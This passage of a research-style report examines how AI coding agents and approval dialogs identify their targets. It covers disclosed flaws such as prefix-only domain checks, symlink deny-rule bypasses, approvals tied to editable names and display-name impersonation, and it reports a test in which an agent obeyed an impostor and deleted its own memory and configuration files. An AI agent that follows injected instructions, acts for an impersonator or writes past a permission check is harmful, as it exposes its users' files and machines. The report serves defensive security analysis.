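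- Secure: an attacker can't make a lookup return the wrong thing, where a stated policy on who owns each name defines "wrong".
- Decentralised: no central authority controls the names.

Domain names are readable and, if users trust the central authorities, secure. Display names in email are readable and decentralised but not secure, because anyone can call themselves Jan Novak. People can't remember hashes or public keys, but these names are secure and decentralised because they are self-authenticating, which means that anyone who has the name and the thing it refers to can check that the two match.

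Wilcox-O'Hearn offered no proof and invited readers to find a counterexample. Finch (2012) objected that the properties aren't independent. A central authority can withdraw a name or give it to someone else, which is an attack on the link between the name and its owner, so a centralised system isn't really secure either. Such a change can also leave an allow rule for a domain out of date.

Blockchains provided the best-known counterexample. In Namecoin, released in 2011, thousands of computers can each keep a copy of one public list of registrations. Adding to the list takes a lot of computation, and the software rejects attempts to register a name that someone else already holds. Many people consider the triangle disproved because the names are readable, there is no central registrar, and a thief would need more computing power than the rest of the network.

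Others dispute that, because copies of the list can differ for a time and a newcomer who connects only to computers run by dishonest people may receive a false one. Even if Namecoin fully meets Wilcox-O'Hearn's definition, the ownership rule it enforces is roughly that a name belongs to whoever registered it first. A speculator can register a company's name before the company does, and a fraudster can register a lookalike. Lookups will correctly return what the speculator or fraudster entered, but a user looking for the company will still reach someone else.

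### Petnames

The petname approach accepts that no single name has all three properties and uses several names together. *Security Usability of Petname Systems* (Ferdous, Jøsang and colleagues, 2009) describes three kinds. A pointer is a globally unique identifier that is hard to forge, such as a public key. A nickname is a name the pointer's owner chooses, and many owners may choose the same one. A petname is a private label that one user gives to one pointer. Within a user's list, petnames and pointers must correspond one to one so that software can translate in both directions.

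A phone's contact list is a familiar approximation of a petname system. When "Mom" calls, the phone has matched the number to a label its owner chose, whatever the caller's own name is. *Petnames* (Lemmer-Webber, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same for web browsers. A user who has given paypal.com a petname would not see it on paypa1.com, even if the two addresses look alike. The browser compares exact addresses, so this also works on lookalikes that nobody has listed as confusable.

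The user might save one Jan's address as "Jan in finance" and the other's as "Jan the supplier". Trusted code would look up the address in the agent's actual request and show the matching petname on the approval screen. The user would see "Send quarterly report to Jan the supplier" and could stop the request. An impostor who writes in as "Jan Novak" would have only a nickname, because the user wouldn't have saved a petname for that address.

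Lemmer-Webber and colleagues also cover people the user has never saved. An edge name is a label that one of the user's contacts has given to a third party. The screen shows the label with its source, so an approver who sees "Company directory ⇒ Jan Novak" knows they are relying on the directory for that name. If two unknown callers use the same nickname, the second appears with a number after it.

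Ferdous and colleagues set out rules for such systems, some of which are especially important when an agent is involved. The user must assign each petname by an explicit action. An agent that could edit the list could label the supplier's address "Jan in finance", perhaps following instructions in an email. The interface must also make it obvious when a pointer has no petname, and warn the user when a new petname resembles an existing one. Ferdous and colleagues argue that a system which follows all their rules meets a published list of usability principles. This is an argument about design, not evidence of how often a busy person would notice a missing petname.

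The private label also inherits any weakness in its pointer. Ferdous and colleagues count email addresses and phone numbers as pointers, but providers reassign both. If the company gives the finance colleague's old address to a new employee, the screen will still show "Jan in finance".

### Comparing identifiers by resource

The table compares the identifiers that an approval could contain for common kinds of target.

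| Identifier | What it fixes | What can still change | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open file handle | One open file on one running machine | The file's contents | The operating system and the program that opened the file |
| Content hash | An exact sequence of bytes | Whether those bytes are still current, and anything they refer to | The designers of the hash function and whoever supplied the hash |
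| Domain with certificate | Control of a domain name when the certificate authority checked | The domain's holder and everything on the site | The domain registry and certificate authorities |
| Public key | Possession of the matching secret key | Who has the secret key and what they sign | The key's holder and whoever linked the key to a person |
| Account number | One account at one bank | The account holder's details and whether the account is open | The bank and whoever supplied the number |
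| Provider-issued record ID | One record in one provider's system | The record's contents, title and permissions | The provider, which must never reuse the ID |
| Package digest | The exact files in one software release | Other packages it downloads and services it contacts | Whoever chose the release and recorded the digest |

A file handle is the most direct of these, but it is short-lived. Once a program closes the file, the descriptor's number may refer to the next file it opens, according to the Linux manual's *close(2)* page. Software that stores the number and uses it later can therefore have the same stale reference problem. A handle also disappears when the program ends, so it doesn't work for an approval that has to last overnight.

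A certificate shows that a site's operator controls the domain in the address bar. The operator of a lookalike domain does control that domain, and so can get a valid certificate for it. Certificates therefore help protect a user or agent when someone intercepts the connection to the right site, but not when the user or agent has gone to the wrong one.

The risk with a public key is in linking it to a person. If Jan loses a phone and creates a new key, the old one stops working, which is safe but inconvenient. Other people then need separate evidence that the new key belongs to Jan, and an impostor can tell the same story about a lost phone. Account numbers have a similar gap because the digits don't show who owns the account, so some banks also check the payee's name.

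A record ID is reliable only if its provider keeps its promise not to reassign it. Under *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (Sakimura and colleagues, 2023), a common standard for signing in to one site with an account from another, a site may rely only on the subject identifier together with the identity of the provider that issued it to identify a user. The provider must never reassign a subject identifier, but email addresses and usernames come with no such guarantee. A draft by OpenID (2025) would let providers change a user's identifier for privacy, but would still require every identifier to be unique over time, because a reused one could connect two people to the same record.

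### Editing a document and running a script

A hash identifies a state, meaning the exact content at one moment, while a handle or record ID identifies an object, whose state can change. Wilcox-O'Hearn's essay distinguishes names that can only refer to one bit pattern from names that a key holder can redirect to something new. Whether an approval should identify a state or an object depends on the action.

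An approval to edit a document has to stay bound to that document as its contents change. Suppose an agent asks to edit the quarterly report at 10:00, a colleague corrects a figure at 10:02, and the user approves the request at 10:05. If the approval contains a hash of the 10:00 version, the edit fails, although this is plainly the document the user meant. Even without the colleague's correction, the agent's first change would alter the hash, and its second would need a new approval.

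A file handle still leads to the same file after someone renames or moves it, but not always after someone saves it. Many editors save by writing a new file and giving it the old one's name. The agent's handle then leads to the old file, which no longer has a name, so the agent's changes are lost when it closes the file. An online document service avoids this if it keeps the same record ID through every save.

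Now suppose the agent asks to run a script that deletes old log files. After the user approves it, but before it runs, someone adds a line that also deletes the backups. A handle or record ID still leads to the same script, so an approval tied to the object would let the new line run. A hash of the approved version no longer matches the script, so the system can refuse to run it. Approval to run a script has to be tied to the script's state when the user approved it, because the user judged what those particular instructions would do.

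The system must also run the same bytes that it hashed, or it leaves open the race that Dean and Hu studied. It can avoid the race by making a private copy of the script, then hashing and running that copy. The hash still covers only the script's own text, so any program the script starts or settings file it reads can change without affecting the hash.

Some actions need both kinds of identity. If the user has read a document and approves "delete the last paragraph", the approval should contain the document's ID and the version they read. If somebody has since added a paragraph, the system should ask again. Emailing a report also needs both, because the attachment should be the exact version the user checked, while the recipient should be the same person even if their mailbox has changed. Some designs go further and have the approval cover a digest of the action's whole effect.

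### Connecting an identifier to what the user meant

A SHA-256 digest is usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. An approval screen could accurately identify each attachment by its digest, but users couldn't tell from it whether the agent had picked this quarter's report or last quarter's. Account numbers and record IDs are shorter but not much more informative. Some program therefore has to translate between the identifier and words the user understands, and an error in that translation can send the action to the wrong target, just as an ambiguous name can.

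For people the user already knows, the translation can rely on a record from outside the current task. The entry "Jan in finance" could point to an employee ID in the company directory, and the mail system could look up the current address for that ID when it sends the message. If Jan leaves, the lookup fails and the message does not go to whoever has the old address. But a stable identifier also preserves any mistake in the original entry. A user who saved the contact from a forged email will keep approving messages to the forger.

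A first payment to a new supplier is harder to verify because the user has no earlier record of the account. The identifier has to come from another source, such as a business directory or a phone call to the supplier. If the agent finds the account number in an email and also writes the label beside it, the approval screen shows only the agent's guess about who owns the account.

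## Flaws disclosed in deployed agents

Vendors have shipped agents with many of the naming errors described so far, and public records describe how each agent failed. When a researcher finds a security flaw and the vendor confirms it, the flaw usually gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list maintained by MITRE, which also maintains a catalogue of flaw types. Other databases copy these records and add to them, including the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and one run by the software company GitLab.

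A single CVE record is enough to establish that a failure can happen in a real product, and similar records from competing vendors point to a shared design habit. The records can't establish how often agents act on the wrong target or how much harm results, because flaws are recorded only where somebody looked for them. OpenClaw, an open-source framework whose agents run commands and answer messages, received 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) notes that the project became hugely popular before it had a mature process for handling reports, which made it an attractive subject for researchers. A rival with ten advisories might be safer, or researchers might have paid it less attention.

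### Checks that read only part of a name

Claude Code's web-fetching tool doesn't ask for approval if a page is on a trusted domain such as docs.python.org. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24052*, published on 3 February 2026, versions before 1.0.111 tested only whether an address began with a trusted domain. The record's example, modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com, passes this test although it belongs to whoever holds example.com. An attacker who registered such a name could have received requests from the agent, possibly containing private data, without the user seeing a prompt.

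Claude Code also trusted huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish AI models. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the agent could fetch any address on that host without a permission prompt, including files in an attacker's own repository, even if the user had restricted the agent's tools. Hugging Face counts downloads, so an attacker who had planted instructions in the agent's context could use those counts to get information out. The check identified the host correctly, so comparing the whole hostname would not have prevented this flaw. A hostname only shows who runs a site, and the operator of a site like this didn't write most of its pages. The flaw was present from version 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, so it remained after the prefix test was fixed.

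The third case involves Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor protects certain configuration files from the agent because changes to them can make the editor run new programs. NVD's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) records that this protection was case-sensitive in version 1.6.23 and earlier. On a case-insensitive file system, the check therefore missed a protected file if its name was written with different capitals. An attacker could use prompt injection to change the file and then run code on the user's machine. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7.

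Missing an alias is more serious in a list of protected files, where it leaves the file unprotected, than in an allow-list, where the user only gets an unnecessary prompt.

### A prohibition that failed twice

Before version 2.1.7, Claude Code could use a symbolic link to read a file that the user's deny rules forbade it to read. MITRE's record of the flaw, *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026), is dated 6 February 2026 and numbered CVE-2026-25724. Claude Code now checks both the link's path and the target's path, which would prevent this bypass.

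GitLab lists an earlier failure of this kind, CVE-2025-59829, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.120. The records don't show whether that fix was incomplete or a later change undid it. An automatic test that tries to read a forbidden file through a link could catch either problem if run before every release.

The two databases also give the second flaw different severity scores. The CVE record gives it 2.3 out of 10 (low), while GitLab gives it 7.5 (high). The scores use different versions of the scoring system, but they also reflect different judgements. The CVE record rates the possible loss of confidential data as low, and GitLab rates it as high. Both scores estimate what an attack could do, not what happened to users. The CVE record has a field for known attacks, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA set to "none", but it did so 90 minutes after the record appeared, so the entry is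 weak evidence about the months since.

### Approvals that outlived what the user approved

Cursor can start outside programs listed in a project's configuration file. Each entry has a name and a command, and Cursor asks the user to approve an entry the first time it appears. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name. Someone who could edit a shared repository could therefore wait for a colleague to approve a harmless command, then replace it with another under the same name, and the colleague's editor would run the new command without asking for approval. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) lists versions 1.2.4 and earlier as affected.

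Check Point, the security company where Charikov and colleagues work, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025. Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. When Charikov and colleagues tested the new version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new prompt. Some of these prompts are unnecessary, but the strict comparison means that Cursor doesn't have to determine which changes are harmless. The comparison still covers only the entry's own text, not a script that the approved command starts.

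GitLab's *CVE-2026-32979* (2026) describes a flaw of that kind in OpenClaw, which affected commands that run local code through an interpreter, a program that reads a script and carries it out. If OpenClaw couldn't tell exactly which file a command would run, it could accept the user's approval and then run code that someone had changed in the meantime. Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw refuses to run such a command unless it can bind the approval to exactly one local file, as Kodem's *CVE-2026-32979* explains. As a result, it also refuses some harmless commands whose files it can't identify.

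It would be hard to count cases like these by searching the databases for the flaw classes described earlier.

| Record | Product | Fixed in version | Record published | Main class in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54136 | Cursor | 1.3 | 1 August 2025 | CWE-78, command injection |
| CVE-2025-59944 | Cursor | 1.7 | 3 October 2025 | CWE-178, case sensitivity |
| CVE-2026-24052 | Claude Code | 1.0.111 | 3 February 2026 | CWE-601, redirection to an untrusted site |
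| CVE-2026-25724 | Claude Code | 2.1.7 | 6 February 2026 | CWE-61, symbolic link following |
| CVE-2026-32979 | OpenClaw | 2026.3.11 | 13 March 2026 | CWE-367, time of check to time of use |
| CVE-2026-54316 | Claude Code | 2.1.163 | 17 June 2026 | CWE-183, permissive list of allowed inputs |

Only three of the six flaws are in a class that concerns names, links or timing. The other three are classified by what an attacker could do with the flaw or under a general fault in the list. A search of the naming classes would miss the two web-address cases and the approval that followed an entry's name.

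### Display names that confer authority

An agent also has to identify the people who give it instructions. OpenClaw keeps an allow-list of accounts for each messaging platform, which is a standing approval for those people to use the agent. Suwansathit and colleagues found that 119 of the 470 advisories concerned the part of OpenClaw that receives messages. They trace the volume to one recurring mistake, which was identifying senders by details that the senders could change. Each of the 15 platform adapters implemented its own allow-list check, so fixing one did not fix the others.

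The mistake kept appearing after the period they studied. NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) reports that OpenClaw compared display names on the chat service Discord with the allow-list, although every account has a permanent user ID. Anyone with a Discord account could take a listed person's display name and gain that person's access. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* describes the same error for Slack, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) describes it for Matrix. OpenClaw fixed the error for Slack in release 2026.5.3 and for Discord in 2026.5.7.

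An agent can make this mistake without any faulty list. In a test reported in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026), a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already dealt with the researcher, it noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no history to compare with. There it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its memory and configuration files. The researcher was also able to reassign administrative access.

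Several of the researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one found this route, so the case doesn't indicate how often such an attempt would succeed. The case shows that a stable identifier helps only if the agent has the right value to compare it with. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's permanent instructions, which would carry over to new channels. They call this a partial remedy, since an agent that works across many services may not have a dependable ID for its owner on each one. The remedy also leaves the comparison to the model, which a persuasive message might sway.

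### One file in the dialog and another on the disk

In July 2026 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw it had found in six coding assistants. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes projects in which a file that looks ordinary is a symbolic link to a sensitive file outside the project. The assistant offered to edit the ordinary-looking file, but the edit changed the sensitive one. In the worst case, an attacker who had prepared the project could take over the developer's machine.

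The six products failed in different ways, and only three of them asked the user before writing.

| Product | Reported to vendor (2026) | What Wiz observed | Vendor's response by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 February | The dialog showed the link's name | Rejected on 15 February |
| Google Antigravity | 26 February | The dialog showed the link's path | Fixed on 22 May |
| Cursor | 27 February | The dialog showed the link's path | Fixed on 5 June |
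| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | It wrote first and then offered to undo | Fixed on 27 May |
| Windsurf | 2 March | It wrote first and then asked the user to accept or reject | Acknowledged on 23 June, no fix |
| Augment | 12 and 14 February | It read and wrote without asking | Acknowledged on 24 February, no fix |

The last three products wrote to disk before getany approval, so an accurate dialog would have changed nothing unless the vendor also made the write wait for an answer. Wiz therefore recommends that vendors resolve links before they show a prompt, warn the user if the resolved path is outside the project, and never write to disk before the user agrees.

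According to Wiz, some of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the file was a link, but the user saw only the harmless name. The evidence is slightly unclear because Wiz attributes one quoted remark to both Claude Code and Augment, but it also quotes a second remark from Claude Code to the same effect. If Wiz is right, the information the user lacked was already available inside the product, though trusted rendering would still be the safest way to show it.

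Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the behaviour as a vulnerability. Amazon published CVE-2026-12958 and Cursor published CVE-2026-50549, while Google was still considering a CVE record. Each company released a fix about three months after Wiz's report, and Amazon's reached most customers automatically. The makers of Augment and Windsurf confirmed receiving the reports but told Wiz nothing further. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* advised users of those two products to watch for updates.

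### Anthropic's answer and the disputed dates

Anthropic replied to Wiz within a day, saying that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model" (the list of attacks a product is supposed to withstand). Before Claude Code starts work in a new folder, it asks the user to confirm that they trust the folder. In Wiz's scenario, the user had done that and had also approved the edit. Anthropic closed the report as "informative", meaning useful to know but not a vulnerability.

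Wiz found that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 resolve links, show the user where they lead, and warn before writing to sensitive files. Wiz asked Anthropic whether its report had prompted the change and received a message declining to comment. On 7 July, the day before Wiz published, Anthropic said that this message had been an automatic reply. It said the warning resulted from an internal review and had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw.

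This doesn't fit with Wiz's findings. Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, but that version came after 2.1.32 and should have contained the warning. Anthropic's February reply, as Wiz quotes it, doesn't mention a warning either, although citing a recent fix would have been simpler than arguing about threat models. The warning may have covered only some kinds of link or file, in which case Wiz's test could have missed it. Neither company has published enough to explain the discrepancy.

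*SymJack* (2026), published in May by the security company Adversa AI, describes a related attack in which the approval prompt also named a link but not its destination. Adversa AI saw no resolved path in the prompt in Claude Code 2.1.128 but did in 2.1.129. The attack used a different tool from the one Wiz tested, so this later date doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, which covered only the dialog for editing and writing files. It does suggest that Anthropic added the protection one tool at a time. Adversa AI describes its report as "rejected on paper, and fixed in practice" by Anthropic.

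At least one route may still be open. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a Korean news report from 17 November, describes a researcher's finding about the Claude Code extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. In version 2.1.322, the extension's approval window still showed only the link's path, while the command-line version showed the destination. The extension has more than 30 million installations. Anthropic closed this report as informative too.

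### Who is responsible for a deceptive folder

Other vendors have agreed with Anthropic. When Adversa AI reported its attack, Google declined to treat it as a flaw in its command-line agents, arguing that a user who downloads a malicious project and approves a command is attacking themselves. OpenAI called the attack theoretical and pointed out that the user approves the command. Cursor closed the report as a duplicate because another researcher had already reported the underlying flaw.

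The case for this position is stronger than those short replies suggest. A developer who trusts a project usually then builds it and runs its code with all of their own permissions. An attacker who controls the project can put harmful code there and does not need a misleading dialog, so a warning about links would block one route and leave an easier one open. Links also have many legitimate uses, such as sharing one settings file between projects, and a warning for each would give users more prompts to click through. And if a vendor had to protect users from everything a malicious folder might contain, asking whether they trust it would have little point.

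Wiz answers that consent requires accurate information. Someone who agrees to an edit of a project's settings hasn't agreed to a change in the file that controls who can log in to their computer. Their earlier answer that they trusted the folder's contents doesn't cover that file, which is somewhere else on the disk. Similarly, the user who approved a report for "Jan Novak" hadn't agreed to send it to the supplier.

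Trust in a folder can also become outdated, because other people can change its contents. The researcher in 송's report points out that Git stores symbolic links along with other files. If an attacker takes over one engineer's account and adds a link to a shared repository, colleagues receive it the next time they synchronise, perhaps months after they said they trusted the folder. A single decision to trust a folder therefore has much the same weakness as CVE-2025-54136, in which Cursor let an approval stand after somebody had changed what it referred to. Cursor accepted that as a vulnerability.

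The researcher also asks why the extension requests approval for a link that leads outside the folder if trusting the folder already covers its links. The request implies that the user is letting the agent cross a boundary. According to 송, Anthropic replied that the approval window is a sufficient safeguard and that the details shown in it are not part of the security control. But if the details don't matter, the user has confirmed only that the agent may do something. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's answer to Wiz, which relied on the user having explicitly confirmed a permission prompt.

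Anthropic has taken responsibility for some flaws involving links in trusted folders. It accepted CVE-2026-25724, in which a link defeated a deny rule, and the flaw in GCVE's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp*, in which Claude Code followed a link and wrote outside the project without asking. In the Wiz case, however, a dialog appeared. Anthropic's position therefore depends heavily on that dialog being a real safeguard, which is hard to argue if the dialog shows the wrong destination.

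The rules for reporting flaws are also in dispute. Adversa AI was told that Anthropic's reporting programme excludes links that bypass permission prompts. Adversa AI read this exclusion as covering shortcuts that developers create for themselves, though it thought Anthropic's reading was defensible too. The researcher in 송's report couldn't find such an exclusion in the programme's public guide.

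Three of Wiz's six vendors released fixes, but that doesn't settle whether the behavior is a vulnerability. A company may fix something it doesn't consider a vulnerability, and Google accepted one report about links while declining another. The argument that a trusted project can do harm anyway holds for a developer about to run its code, but not for someone who asks an agent to look through an unfamiliar project before deciding whether to run anything. The misleading dialog exposes that person to a new danger.

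Wiz has the better argument about the dialog, whatever one thinks about trusting folders. A program can resolve a link in a fraction of a second, while a user has to leave the dialog, open a terminal and resolve the path by hand. The researcher in 송's report advises people to do this until Anthropic changes the extension.

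## Measurements of lookalike and stale names in use

CVE records can't show how often misleading names cause losses. To estimate that, researchers need a setting where they can count both failed and successful attempts. One of the best is Ethereum, a payment network whose public ledger records every transfer, including those sent to the wrong account.

### Lookalikes in a payment history

Ethereum identifies an account by an address of 40 hexadecimal digits, which few people can remember. Wallet programs often show only the first and last few digits, and many users copy a payee's address from their list of recent transactions. In address poisoning, an attacker creates an address with the same first and last digits as one the victim has paid, then gets it into the victim's transaction list, where the victim may copy it by mistake when making the next payment.

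Anyone can add misleading entries to the list by sending a fraction of a cent or a counterfeit token. Common token programs also let an outsider record a transfer of zero from a victim's account, which looks like a payment the victim made earlier.

*The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss of about $70 million in May 2024. The victim first sent a small amount to the right address. Within minutes, an address with the same first four and last six digits appeared in the victim's history, and about an hour later the victim sent the main payment there. If the small payment was a test, it confirmed the right address but not the one that received the main payment.

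### One success in 13,400 attempts

Dau and colleagues searched the ledger from 1 November 2022 to 7 May 2025. A ledger doesn't record intentions, so they classified transfers by their pattern. For genuine tokens, the procedure is as follows:

1. Select transfers worth less than $3 between two ordinary accounts.
2. Check whether the recipient had earlier paid the same token to a different address that shares at least its first three and last three digits with the sender's. If so, count the small transfer as poisoning.
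3. If a transfer of zero doesn't meet this condition, repeat the search with the roles reversed, since attackers can make such transfers appear to come from the victim.
4. Count a later payment from the targeted account to the lookalike as a victim transfer.

Similar rules cover ether (the network's own currency) and 55,064 counterfeit tokens. Dau and colleagues also count 29 cases in which one account received the lookalike and another account, which had dealt with the same payee, made the payment. The rules can wrongly include someone who deliberately owns two similar addresses, and they miss lookalikes with fewer matching digits.

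The search found 56,363,713 poisoning transfers and 4,209 victim transfers, so about one attempt in 13,400 succeeded. Victims lost about $166 million.

The rate per targeted account is much higher than the rate per attempt, because attackers try the same account many times. In *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that attackers had targeted 1.33 million Ethereum accounts and that 1,502 of those accounts, about 1 in 890, had paid a lookalike. Neither rate is the chance that a person who copies from a polluted list picks the wrong entry, because the ledger doesn't show how many later payments people made by copying from the list.

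Attackers can still profit from such a low success rate because attempts are cheap and a few victims lose enormous sums. Dau and colleagues' totals come to $2.95 in losses per attempt, and Tsuchiya and colleagues put the cost of an attempt on Ethereum at about a dollar. In Tsuchiya and colleagues' data, attackers spent roughly $10,000 on about 10,000 attempts for each success. The median loss of $2,160 would not cover that cost, but the mean loss of $45,653 would. In the later data, two payments of about $70 million and $20 million make up more than half of all losses, although the company that issued the token froze the $20 million.

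Attackers improve their odds by choosing accounts with large balances and frequent payments. Tsuchiya and colleagues grouped the attacks by who appeared to run them. The seven largest groups each took in between 1.5 and 24 times what they spent on transactions, not counting the cost of generating addresses. Some small groups lost money.

Tsuchiya and colleagues also found 681 payments in the ledger, worth $5.5 million, to addresses that were almost certainly typing mistakes. These addresses matched the intended one in more digits than an attacker could feasibly arrange, and nobody ever moved the money. The sum is about a fifteenth of what they attribute to poisoning, but it includes only payments to addresses that closely resemble the intended one. A payment to the wrong one of two genuine contacts, as in the Jan Novak example, looks like an ordinary payment in the ledger.

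### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the two sets of results for Ethereum.

| | Dau and colleagues | Tsuchiya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2022 to May 2025 | July 2022 to June 2024 |
| Victims' payments covered | Ether and 100 leading tokens | Major stablecoins, which track the dollar |
| Matching digits required | First 3 and last 3 | First 3 and last 4 |
| Poisoning transfers | 56,363,713 | 17,365,954 |
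| Victim transfers | 4,209 | 1,738 |
| Losses | $166.3 million | $79.3 million |
| Attempts per victim transfer | 13,391 | 9,992 |

The studies largely agree where they overlap. Dau and colleagues' records include 92.6% of the poisoning transfers that Tsuchiya and colleagues found. Most of the extra attempts come from the longer period, the addition of ether and a different method for recognising counterfeit tokens. The looser rule on matching digits makes little difference. When Tsuchiya and colleagues tried it on a sample, they found 0.36% more attempts and one more apparent victim, which was a false alarm.

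The gap in losses is about $87 million, and the May 2024 payment accounts for roughly $70 million of it. Tsuchiya and colleagues recorded the attempt but not the payment, because the victim paid in a token that isn't a stablecoin. An earlier study, Guan and Li's *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack*, confirmed about $90 million in losses and put the possible total at up to $144 million. Because a few payments make up so much of the losses, the number of victim transfers is a steadier measure than the amount lost.

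Tsuchiya and colleagues also studied Binance Smart Chain, a similar network where an attempt costs about a cent. They counted 252.7 million attempts and 4,895 successes, or one in about 51,600. The success rate was a fifth of Ethereum's, yet nearly three times as many payments went to the wrong address. A success rate may therefore fall because attackers are trying more often, without users being any safer.

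An upgrade in December 2025 cut Ethereum's fees sixfold, according to The Defiant's *Fusaka Upgrade Fuels Record Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026). Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* reports that transfers of less than a cent in USDT, a widely used stablecoin, rose from 4.2 million in the 90 days before the upgrade to 29.9 million in the 90 days after. One user received more than 89 alerts after making two payments. Coin Metrics' *Ethereum’s Post Fusaka Activity Surge* analysed 227 million changes to stablecoin balances between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 38% involved less than a cent.

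Etherscan points out that some of these tiny transfers are legitimate. Neither company counted victims. The figure of one in 13,400 covers the period before the upgrade, and the current rate could be quite different.

### Package names that models invent

A poisoned history contains an imitation of a real account, whereas AI models that write code can recommend software packages that don't exist. If nobody has registered the invented name, the installation fails harmlessly. But anyone with an email address can register names on PyPI and npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript. If someone has registered the invented name, a user who approves the installation command gets whatever that person has published.

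Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a study in which Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Churilov put the same almost 40,000 programming questions to five newer models, which gave 199,840 answers. About half the questions came from the forum Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the rest. A package name counted as invented if no package had that name when the model answered. Churilov checked each name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

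| Model or group | Invented share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Commercial models in the earlier study, average | 5.2% |
| Open-source models in the earlier study, average | 21.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best in the earlier study | 3.59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

The best of the newer models is no better than the best in the earlier study. The open-source result has improved greatly, but DeepSeek V3.2 is the only open model in the new test, and Churilov warns that smaller open models may still invent names at the old rates. All five models date from before April 2026. None could look up a package before answering, so an agent with access to the registry might invent fewer names.

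The rates are about a fifth lower than in earlier versions of Churilov's paper, mainly because those versions counted many correct references as inventions when Python code referred to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. A security tool that compares only names could raise the same false alarms.

An invented name becomes dangerous only when someone registers it. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them to reserve the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

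The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov's list of such names was accidentally public for six months, but people registered the listed names no more often than other names. With so few registrations, the comparison could have detected only a large increase, such as one from 1% to about 10.5%.

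### Skill names and the limits of checking that a name exists

Agents can also extend themselves with skills, which are small packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked four models and eight agent set-ups to recommend skills for 15,000 prompts. They took 5,000 prompts from developer forums and based the other 10,000 on descriptions of real skills, so that a correct answer existed. They counted a name as invented only if they could not find it in the skill registries or on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

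Every set-up produced invented names, at rates from 6.5% to 62.0%. The mean was 43.1% on the forum questions and 29.4% on the descriptions. These rates can't be compared directly with the much lower rates for packages, because Yuan and colleagues count each distinct name once, however often a model gives it, while Churilov counts every mention. The rates also exclude the many prompts that produced no recommendation. Claude Code recommended nothing for 90.9% of the prompts, and 34.6% of the 234 distinct names it did recommend were invented.

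Most of the models had finished training before the skills format appeared in December 2025, so Yuan and colleagues gave them web search and told them to use it. The models still invented skill names. Many of these names describe a common task or repeat the name of a well-known program, so a search finds plenty of pages about the task or program even though nobody has published a skill with that name.

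Asking the models to check names worked no better. When the invented names were their own, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on real and on invented names) was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter for misspellings would not help much either, because the median invented name was six edits away from the nearest real one.

A registry lookup catches an invented name that nobody has registered, but it can't show whether a registered name leads to the intended package. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer and found that about half of the package names its detector flagged already existed on PyPI. This is weaker evidence than the larger studies provide. Raj and Sahu wrote their 300 prompts by hand and designed about a third to provoke errors. Their detector also judged existing packages mainly by their number of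 maintainers and whether they linked to a code repository, so some flagged packages may be legitimate.

A better method is to make the model choose from real names. Yuan and colleagues gave four open models a list of the ten closest real skills for each prompt, and the average rate of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. However, even the best-defended system named the right skill for only about one prompt in six, largely because it often gave no answer. Yuan and colleagues conclude that registries also need to reserve names that models are likely to invent, and that agents should recommend skills only through a verified channel.

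### References that outlast their targets

A name can also stop leading to the right thing. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. Two of the marketplaces only list skills that other people store on GitHub, and about a fifth of their entries (21,800 of roughly 112,600) were for skills that were no longer there.

Most of these references fail, but a few lead to a name that a stranger can claim. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that outsiders could have taken over, affecting 121 skills, or about one listing in a thousand. People had installed one of those skills more than 1,000 times.

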